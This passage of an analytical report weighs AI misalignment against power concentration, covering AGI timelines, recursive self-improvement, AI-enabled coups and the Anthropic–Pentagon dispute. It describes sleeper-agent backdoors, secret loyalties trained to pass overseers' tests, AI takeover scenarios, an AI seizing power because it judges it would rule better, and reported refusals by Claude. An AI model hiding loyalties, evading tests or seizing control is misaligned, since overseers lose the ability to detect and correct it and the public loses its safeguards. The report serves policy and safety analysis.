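Better alignment would not solve the problem Duvenaud describes, because the AI systems in his account have the goals their operators intended, and the harm comes from competition between companies and states. It would help in the first part of Christiano's essay, where AI systems have the wrong goals. Duvenaud also doesn't particularly fear that one party will take power and keep it, so someone persuaded by his argument might stop putting misalignment first without putting power concentration first instead.

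But Duvenaud doesn't think gradual disempowerment makes the other risks unlikely. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some of their influence, and then either alignment fails or something takes over much faster. Counting all these possibilities, he puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%.

He also believes research on loss of control is still massively underfunded. He thinks gradual disempowerment gets even less attention relative to its importance, which raises the value of extra work on it, but that progress is far harder. Some of that work is less neglected than it looks, because many people already want better institutions.

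### How close AI was to accelerating its own progress in 2026

AI was doing much more AI research in 2026 than a year earlier. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. A more demanding measure counts only the research and development work that AI carries out while people supervise it in broad terms. By that measure AI's share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so this isn't an independent measurement.

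Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, nonetheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. The findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster. AI also helps with the rest, but people still have to direct and check much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that it will not inevitably gain this ability.

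People call this process "recursive self-improvement", but the term is confusing. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully automated research or for progress that keeps accelerating. Someone who says it has begun may mean only that engineers use AI to write code.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask a more precise question: would AI progress keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power? The condition r > 1 describes what happens after AI has taken over all the research. Theirs also applies while people still do much of it. Acceleration sustains itself if

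(return to research) × (research gain per unit of AI capability) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and on this scale the third term is about 6.5. The middle term must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

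The real figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold improvement over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Nine per cent is probably too high as an average for the period, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true improvement was only twofold, the average is about four per cent. But the effect of each point has probably been increasing, so for the latest models it may be closer to the threshold than the average is.

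The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall from 15% to about 11% if the return to research were 1.4, which is near the middle of the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. This is only a rough check, because those estimates measure research input differently. The available evidence suggests that AI progress has not reached self-sustaining acceleration, but the remaining gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

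*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI development can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, so researchers can't just wait until they see progress speed up. Progress can also be fast when AI development hasn't crossed the threshold, for example because human researchers have become more productive. Better data on how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI would help distinguish these cases, and Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish it.

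Forecasters disagree about how likely AI progress is to speed up sharply. In a study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters gave it 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to autonomously build its own successor. Clark's forecast doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower ones, because AI could build its successor without speeding up progress much.

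The acceleration might also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to happen soon in areas where computers can check results quickly, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. An AI system that was superhuman at hacking but poor at politics and business would struggle to take over a country by itself. A president or chief executive could make up for some of these weaknesses. Davidson notes that people have the formal authority to set up organisations and buy military equipment, which AI would lack without human allies. A researcher who expects a fast takeoff only in certain skills therefore has more reason to put power concentration first than one who expects AI to surpass people at everything at once.

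## How soon AGI is expected

In the Summit survey, people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. However, the expected date alone should not affect which risk a researcher puts first, because the chance that capable AI arrives multiplies both risks in the ranking formula and so cancels out.

The two groups' dates weren't far apart. Half of the respondents gave a year between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave one after 2045. The organisers' definition of AGI also covered physical jobs, and one respondent said this made their date one to three years later. Somebody who expected AI to master desk work in 2031 and robots to master physical work in 2034 would have been in the late group. So if dates affect priorities, even a difference of about five years seems to matter.

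### Less time to finish alignment

The sooner AGI arrives, the less time there is for alignment research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think 2027 will probably bring a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which they define as AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also think that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put everyone in an extremely bad position.

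This is a good reason to think that an early date makes AI takeover more likely, but it doesn't by itself show that extra alignment work does more good. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment is equally likely to be solved in any of the 20 years from 2030 to 2049, and assumes that unaligned AGI always takes over and that extra work would bring the solution forward by one year.

| | AGI at the start of 2032 | AGI at the start of 2045 |
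|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is unsolved when AGI arrives | 90% | 25% |
| Chance that one year's faster research prevents this | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that AI does not take over, so a human takeover is still possible | 10% | 75% |

AI takeover is 3.6 times as likely with the early AGI date. But the extra work helps only if the solution would otherwise have come in the first year after AGI, and the chance of that is 5% for both dates. In the formula, m rises by a factor of 3.6 and t_M falls by the same factor.

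Misalignment still gains priority relative to power concentration, because a human takeover can happen only if AI has not already taken over. A human takeover is therefore possible in 10% of futures instead of 75%. If nothing else changes, the ratio of misalignment's priority to power concentration's rises 7.5-fold, entirely because the case for work on power concentration is weaker.

These results depend on spreading the probability evenly. If the researcher thought alignment would most likely be solved around 2035, extra work would be most valuable if AGI arrived around then. It would be less valuable if AGI arrived in 2028, when speeding up research by a year would probably still not be enough, or in 2048, when the problem would probably have been solved anyway.

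In this example, pausing the development of more capable AI for a year helps exactly as much as speeding up alignment research by a year, provided that alignment research continues during the pause. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A researcher can therefore turn to politics because alignment is unfinished and still be putting misalignment first.

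### Institutions that change slowly

Political safeguards may take even longer than research. A law on who can command military AI has to pass a legislature, and the armed forces must then change how they buy and test equipment. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may think this work would come too late, while someone who expects it in 2045 may see plenty of time. On this explanation, an early date lowers t_H, the share of the human takeover risk that extra work removes.

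But an early date also raises h, the chance of a human takeover, because a government that has made no rules about AI is easier to capture. The arithmetic in the table applies here too. Bringing a reform forward by a year helps if it would otherwise have come just too late, which may be at least as likely with an early AGI as with a late one. Slow institutions are a reason to favour misalignment work only if the usual reforms would take so long that speeding them up makes no difference.

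Some safeguards can also be set up quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes requirements for independent auditing developing slowly through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress. But Anthropic has already promised six people from METR much the same access to its offices and researchers as its own employees have. A company can make such an arrangement in weeks, though it can end it just as easily. A researcher who expects AGI soon and worries about human takeover could work on such measures instead of switching to misalignment.

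If slow institutions explained the Summit result, people who expected AGI early should also have been less keen than the others on work against human takeover. This can't be checked from the organisers' summary, which splits the answers by expected AGI date only for misaligned AI.

### Expecting a fast takeoff as well

People who expect AGI soon may also expect AI to improve quickly once it arrives, since AI that speeds up AI research would bring AGI sooner and make later progress faster. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the two together. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group expected AI to speed up AI research less before then.

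Shorter timelines can still go with a slower expected takeoff. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier but lowered its probability of very fast takeoffs, because its model now accounted for the training a company needs to do before it can use a software improvement. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected automated coding sooner than Lifland did, but expected AI that outperforms top experts at everything later.

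A bigger problem is that a fast takeoff raises both risks. This explanation therefore accounts for the Summit result only if respondents thought more about misaligned AI arriving without warning than about the lead one company could gain.

### Beliefs that spread through the same circle

Researchers may get both their dates and their priorities from the people around them. Mother Jones describes the groups that mainly fear existential risk from AI as a small world, in which two of the most prominent voices, Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, are married to each other. In the August forecast, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated how fast AI's help with coding was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested it was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

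Deferring to well-informed colleagues is reasonable, but it can create a correlation between two beliefs that don't affect each other. For example, there could be two circles of 50 researchers. In the first, 80% expect AGI early and 80% want more work on misalignment. In the second, both figures are 20%. Even if the two beliefs are unrelated within each circle, they will be correlated across all 100 researchers.

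| | Expect AGI early | Of these, want more misalignment work | Expect AGI late | Of these, want more misalignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First circle | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Second circle | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Both together | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

A survey of all 100 would find that people who expect AGI early were more than twice as likely to want more misalignment work, even though changing someone's forecast would not change whether they wanted it. The Summit had guests from several such circles, so this could account for some of its result, but it is impossible to tell how much without knowing each respondent's circle.

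### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful survey question would be where the next $10,000 should go if AGI arrives in 2029, and where it should go if AGI arrives in 2045. Because each researcher answers for both dates, their social circle can't explain any difference between the two answers. The survey could also cover takeoff speed, the chance that alignment will be finished in time, and where researchers trained.

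| Explanation | What the survey should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Unfinished alignment | Supposing 2029 moves money to misalignment, mostly among people who think alignment would be finished by 2045 |
| Slow institutions | Supposing 2029 moves money out of laws and treaties, but not out of safeguards that a company can adopt quickly |
| Fast takeoff | Among people who expect the same takeoff speed, those with early and late dates have similar priorities |
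| Shared circle | Supposing a different date changes little, and the link disappears among people who trained together |

More than one of these could be true. People are unreliable judges of what they would do if they believed something else, so it would be even better to ask the same researchers every year when they expect AGI and what they prioritize, and see whether those who change one answer later change the other.

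### How far apart the dates were in 2026

Outside the Summit, the range of dates is much wider. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as a group of superforecasters. Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which is still open. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of the question with the same title and criteria. The Metaculus estimate below comes from a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, saved in March 2026.

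| Forecasters | When | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Metaculus, as saved by Longterm Wiki | March 2026 | One system that reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with probing judges, among other criteria | Median September 2032 |
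| Summit attendees | February 2026 | AI that could fully automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025, including physical ones | Median 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As for the experts below | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

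Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it does. Its median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance that the median represents gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the same method gives even odds by the late 2050s. Lifland and colleagues leave out deliberate slowdowns, so someone who agreed with them about the technology but expected governments to intervene would give a later date.

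Different definitions can't explain all of the gap between the two forecasts. The AI Futures Project's date is about two decades earlier than the institute's, even though its definition is stricter in one respect, requiring an AI to beat the top experts rather than just the 90th percentile.

The forecasts also come from different months, and on 5 November 2026 METR published new evidence from 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of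 a speedup that large by November was below 4% in their most aggressive model.

Their dates moved a lot as a result. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he and all his co-authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Metaculus's median had barely moved by March from its earlier estimate of July 2032, but both figures are older than METR's report.

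80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecaster and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. The surveyed experts' short-term forecasts look too slow. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open. The METR report is only weak support for great confidence in 2027, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the shift toward shorter timelines but gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat less than even odds, and worries that some people are overreacting.

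### What happens if the dates converge

Evidence that everybody sees can bring forecasts of when AGI will arrive closer together, because the people it surprises most change their forecasts most. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that he made only minor changes after METR's report because he had made the major ones earlier. Others in the field were catching up with his forecast.

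If expecting AGI soon causes researchers to put misalignment first, the split over priorities should narrow as those who expect it later move their dates earlier. It should narrow somewhat even if nobody's date changes, because the first two explanations depend on the time remaining. In 2031, a researcher who expects AGI in 2036 will have five years left, the same as someone in 2026 who expected it in 2031. If shared circles explain the link, researchers could agree on dates and remain as divided over priorities as before. Agreement might even sharpen the split, since researchers with only one year left would have to choose between two problems that they could work on in turn if they had 20.

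No researcher seems to have published an account of switching their priority between misalignment and power concentration because their timelines changed. The closest examples are reactions to METR's report. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, predicted very rapid progress with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland and colleagues also called for a pause, but the AI Futures Project had published a plan for an international agreement before the report, so earlier dates made an existing request more urgent.

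These researchers all already expected AGI fairly soon and worried about misalignment, so they are a poor test of whether shorter timelines lead someone to put misalignment first. A much better test would be a researcher who had spent years on political safeguards while expecting AGI in 2045, and who then came to expect it in 2028.

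## How far governments and AI companies can be trusted

If AGI arrives in 2028, many of the people in charge of it will be those who run AI companies and governments now. A researcher who expects this has to judge how they would behave. If she says she doesn't trust them, she could mean any of four things:

- *Motive:* some of them would want to seize power.
- *Means:* AI would make them able to.
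- *Checks:* nobody would stop them.
- *Competence:* they would lose control of dangerous AI, whatever they wanted.

A human takeover requires a motive, the means and a failure of checks, so distrust on any of these points raises h, the chance of a human takeover if AI does not take over. Distrust of competence mainly raises m, the chance that agentic AI takes over.

Suppose two researchers say they have little trust in AI companies. One thinks the executives mean well but are careless, and the other thinks they are careful but hungry for power. Both are sure that AI will be agentic, and they agree that takeover by AI and takeover by people would be equally bad and that extra work would remove the same share of each risk.

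| | Thinks leaders are careless | Thinks leaders are ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a leader tries to seize power | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that he has the means | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that nobody stops him | 50% | 50% |
| h (the three multiplied) | 1.25% | 10% |
| m | 30% | 5% |
| Priority of misalignment relative to power concentration | 34 | 0.5 |

A survey question about trust would put these two in the same group, though one has a strong reason to put misalignment first and the other leans towards putting power concentration first. None of the surveys described so far measures the four beliefs separately, so it is unknown whether any of them correlates with either priority.

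The beliefs overlap somewhat. Someone planning a coup would rush to have their AI run as much of the army as possible before a rival's AI did, and that haste would also make an AI takeover more likely. Incompetence can also protect people by causing a coup to fail. Inspectors with the power to halt reckless projects could also halt treasonous ones.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) is mainly about the means of staging a coup and the checks against one. It covers AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Davidson and his co-authors think the people most likely to attempt a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

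Even a dictator has to share some power today to keep his supporters from revolting, and AI that only helps soldiers and officials do their jobs leaves him dependent on them. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson argues that the big change comes when AI can completely replace those soldiers and officials.

The most open route is AI loyal to an institution's leader, like the president's robot army described earlier. Suppose tension with a rival country leads the armed forces to buy such robots in a hurry. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the president's orders, but never settle which comes first when they conflict. The president can then get the robots to carry out a coup by giving them a legal justification that his AI advisers wrote. Strikes don't hurt him because AI can do the strikers' jobs.

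Davidson isn't sure that programming an American army like this would be illegal, since nobody wrote the law with such machines in mind. He also told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with loyal robots making up only 10% of the force, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

The head of an AI company has no such authority over an army, so he would need AI systems with *secret loyalties* to him. Suppose AI already does all his company's research. He worries that the government will take the technology from him or use it badly. He asks his AI for advice, and it suggests building the next generation to refuse any government order he strongly disapproves of. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually into the weapons and communications systems that the company's AI designs for the armed forces. The generals believe they control these systems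 until he gives an order of his own, and he gets to that point without having to recruit any engineers or soldiers.

Researchers have already built crude versions of this, called "sleeper agents". One such model writes sound code until it sees that the year is 2026, then inserts security flaws. Davidson doesn't find these very worrying, partly because an army could keep a secret password from reaching the AI by rewording every instruction first. He worries about future systems that, like a human spy, would do the job well for years and decide for themselves when to act.

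With *exclusive access* to powerful AI, a small group might take power even if nobody had put AI in charge of anything important. One project could get far ahead of the rest, perhaps because of a fast takeoff. Its leaders could then restrict their colleagues' access on security grounds, replace most of the researchers with AI, and use 1% of the project's computing power to work out how to gain control of the country. Millions of copies of the AI would study politics, hacking and new weapons, each doing a month's thinking every day. Without AI, the leaders would have to hire human experts for this work, and any of them could report the plot.

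Davidson is unsure whether exclusive access to AI would be enough for a president to stage a coup. He expects the president would mainly use that access to get loyal AI into the army, for example by asking the AI for a strategy to outmanoeuvre opponents in Congress.

One objection is that other people would have powerful AI too, and could use it to stop the plot. This objection is strongest against exclusive access, which by definition disappears if everyone's AI is about equally good. Secret loyalties would also be harder to hide, because outside auditors would be as capable as the company. But opponents could do little about a president who openly demands loyalty, because even if their AI were equally good, they couldn't install it in robots that the government owns.

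### Where secret loyalties meet misalignment

An AI system secretly loyal to a chief executive would look much like a misaligned one to the generals who test it, because it would pass their tests while pursuing a goal they never intended. It still counts as power concentration in this report because it obeys a person, but investigators who found the hidden goal might not know at first whether somebody had put it there.

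Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can scheme on its own. An AI that developed its own hidden goal would have to work out its situation and pass unfamiliar tests without help, whereas someone plotting to install a secret loyalty could have a million AI systems study the tests and train the new model to pass them. So anyone who takes accidental scheming seriously has good reason to take secret loyalties seriously too. But someone can expect people to build treacherous AI deliberately without expecting it to arise by accident.

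Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that the risk of misalignment might deter a chief executive from using AI to stage a coup. An AI system that can hide its loyalty to him from everybody else might also be hiding a goal of its own from him. Someone with a comfortable life might not attempt a coup that had a one in 20 chance of handing the world to a hostile AI.

Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep some tests that it never trained the AI to pass, and those would still show whether the AI was hiding anything from its makers. An executive who had already decided to sell the system would also have accepted some risk that it was misaligned. But Davidson agreed that a plotter would need to spread his AI faster and more widely than he otherwise would, and that an executive worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that.

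If the executive didn't hesitate and was wrong about the AI, he would seize power with an army that only seemed loyal, and the AI would later remove him and take over. A plotter therefore only has to believe that his AI will obey, even if nobody has solved alignment. This affects the ranking, because some of the work that prevents coups would also prevent AI takeovers that begin as coups.

### Davidson's 10% estimate

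In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years at "10% or something". Without AI, he would have said around 2%. His main reasons for the difference are that he expects AI to improve very fast, sees little interest in regulating AI companies, and thinks the US is doing a poor job of restraining its president. He also expects the danger to arise and be settled within about four years, so voters might get no chance to respond.

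He gave AXRP the same figure, without a time limit, and called it "very made up". His rough reasoning started from conditions he considers fairly likely, such as only a few companies developing superintelligence. He then gave about 40% to each of two steps that seemed less likely to him, that an executive would do something egregious and that it would work.

Multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16%. If the likelier conditions have a combined chance of, say, 70%, the total is 11%, close to his figure. But this covers only a coup by a company, and as Davidson noticed while talking, a president could stage one too. If a presidential coup had the same chances and its uncertain steps were independent of the company's, the total would be about 21%, so his reasoning could support an estimate twice as high as the one he gave.

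There are also reasons for a lower estimate, several of which Davidson raises himself. An executive can't know which tests people will invent later. If someone kept a copy of the model, a new test could expose the secret loyalty five years afterwards. Real armies will also use hundreds of different systems rather than identical robots running one company's AI, and a plotter would need hidden control over enough of them. Contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for sabotage by foreign spies. These obstacles mostly apply to a company. A president working in the open doesn't need to hide anything, but he has to win a series of political fights.

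It is hard to estimate how likely anyone is to have a motive for a coup. Davidson would be very surprised if anybody were planning one today. He thinks the intention would form gradually, as somebody who wants to lead the most important AI project comes to feel that he has to protect it from interference. As an early sign that company leaders use AI to extend their influence, he cites Elon Musk, who he says has altered the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it promotes political views Musk likes, though this is far short of a coup. Davidson's account also makes the motive hard to test, because he would expect to find no plot now.

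Davidson puts the probability of AI takeover at about 10%, the same as his figure for coups, so his ranking of the two depends on how bad each outcome would be and how much good extra work would do. His figure for coups covers only the United States. He thinks the rulers of China and Russia are at least as likely to use AI to make their control permanent, because they have already removed many of the checks that an American president would face.

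### Who should be in the lead

Researchers who worry about power concentration disagree about whom to fear. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and one of Carlsmith's reviewers, expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence and thought it should. He argued that an elected government has a chain of command and constitutional checks that have lasted for centuries, while a private chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He also feared what the Chinese government would do if it built superintelligence first.

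Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has less faith in any of these actors. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but he also included democratic governments and AI companies. He wanted democracies to have powerful AI for their defence, with firm limits on using it against their own citizens. Yet his company builds frontier AI, which makes most sense if he thinks it is better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one.

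Davidson distrusts both presidents and companies, and relies on power staying divided. He told AXRP that he doesn't expect the United States to dominate the rest of the world without a coup, even if it leads in AI. The country has many powerful groups, some committed to democracy, trade or allied countries, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad, but a single ruler could ignore them all.

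Aschenbrenner and Davidson both value America's checks and balances, but they disagree about how well those checks would survive. Davidson is more doubtful, for a reason specific to AI. A constitution restrains a president because judges, officials and soldiers act on it, and AI could replace or bypass them. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's view could still consider power concentration a significant risk, since China or a private company might win the AI race.

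### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best recent evidence on checks comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

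In February 2026 Anthropic refused defence secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to drop the limits (reported in Romanian in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The next month the defence department declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority decided that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had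 prompted the order, not its public statements about AI safety.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

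During the legal dispute, the department was finding other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of 11 September, the department was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. One company's refusal is a weak check if its rivals will do the work, and a court victory after the customer has left does little to restore it.

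The check may be stronger than this suggests, because at least one rival claims to have similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published in July, under which its defence contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If those terms are as strict as they sound, the department did not avoid such limits by changing suppliers. How strict they are depends on their wording and on who decides whether the department has broken them.

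Anthropic says its exclusion after refusing the Pentagon's demands cost it billions of dollars in business, but the company survived. According to Adevărul, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November. A company that depended on military contracts might not take the same risk. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for turning down the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

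None of this shows that anybody in the US government wants to seize power. Any defence department would rather not give a supplier a veto over its operations, and the US department asked only for lawful uses. The case has more to do with whether officials would have the means to seize power. Davidson and his co-authors want military AI that, like human soldiers, sometimes refuses orders, even when a commander insists they are legal.

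The appeals court treated the possibility that an AI might refuse as a security risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and feared that people could die if the AI stopped cooperating during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require bad intent by Anthropic. The ruling gives suppliers more reason to build military AI that obeys commanders.

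The court was also worried about the developer. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the special version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. A developer's control over training would also make secret loyalties possible. Researchers who put power concentration first could therefore disagree about the case, with those who mainly distrust AI executives sympathising with the department and those who mainly distrust presidents sympathising with Anthropic.

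### Other evidence from 2026

In the same month it refused Hegseth's demand, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This is a reason to worry more about misalignment, because it bears on competence, in the broad sense of whether a company will handle dangerous AI carefully when caution puts it at a disadvantage. It isn't evidence that the company wants to seize power, but it does show that a company's promises are a poor check on it.

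That month, Anthropic resisted pressure from the government but gave in to pressure from competition. A single rating of trust in the company would hide this difference, which matters for whether a researcher ranks misalignment first.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could still discover something a company wanted to hide. But if Davidson and his co-authors are right about who is most likely to stage a coup, the accord leaves a head of state and the leaders of AI companies to restrain each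 other, and any of them can withdraw.

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest evidence about AI companies' competence, since OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' part in it and nobody has suggested that an executive wanted it to happen. A researcher who learned only this about AI companies should worry more about misalignment. She might worry slightly less about secret loyalties, since a company that loses track of its agents would struggle to control many of them in secret.

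On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. OpenAI calls the suit unfair, and an accusation doesn't show that its testing is inadequate. But a state official brought the case without needing the president's approval, which is some evidence that a check on AI companies exists outside the federal government. The suit is much weaker evidence about who would restrain a president, because it wouldn't stop him from ordering robots that obey only him.

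## Whether AI takeover or human takeover would be worse

Two researchers who agree on how likely each kind of takeover is can still rank the risks differently if they disagree about how much each would destroy. The ranking model represents these relative losses as the ratio L_M/L_H. The ratio matters most to someone who thinks the two kinds of takeover are about equally likely, as Davidson does.

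In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse, though he describes the piece as a rough research note.

### Davidson's case and his doubts about it

Davidson first compares ordinary AI with ordinary people. He thinks today's models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most humans because of how they are trained. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life still rewards subtler kinds of selfishness. Developers train AI on text full of selfishness, but then reward it only for seeming nice and helpful. They can also monitor it constantly and look at its thinking, which nobody can do with a child.

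But the comparison has to be between an AI that seizes power and a human who does, since the average AI system or person doesn't take over the world. Davidson expects an AI or human that seizes power to be worse than average.

A person who seizes power for himself is likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy. People also hurt one another out of revenge or sadism, motives that Davidson considers much less likely in an AI, even one with strange goals. He also expects a human ruler to make more disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats, unless the ruler takes his AI's advice. But some cruelty is only a means to an end, so a dictator with secure power and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

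An AI takeover would mean that alignment had failed, perhaps completely. Davidson is also much less certain about what future AI will value than about what people value, and this uncertainty counts against AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that values could be scored on a scale where higher is better, and that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for people and 3 for AI systems. Any person or AI that scores below −2 would seize power given the chance.

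| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Share who score below −2 | 2% | 16% |
| Average score of those below −2 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

AI systems have better values than people on average, but their values also vary more, so the AI systems that seize power are worse than the people who do.

Davidson thinks a picture like this is too pessimistic about AI, because whether somebody seizes power depends less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect rules and accept correction. An AI system might take over because it cares about human welfare and thinks it would run things better. If willingness to seize power had nothing to do with how good one's goals are, the AI systems that took over would still average 1 and the people who did so would still average 0. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases, but nobody knows where.

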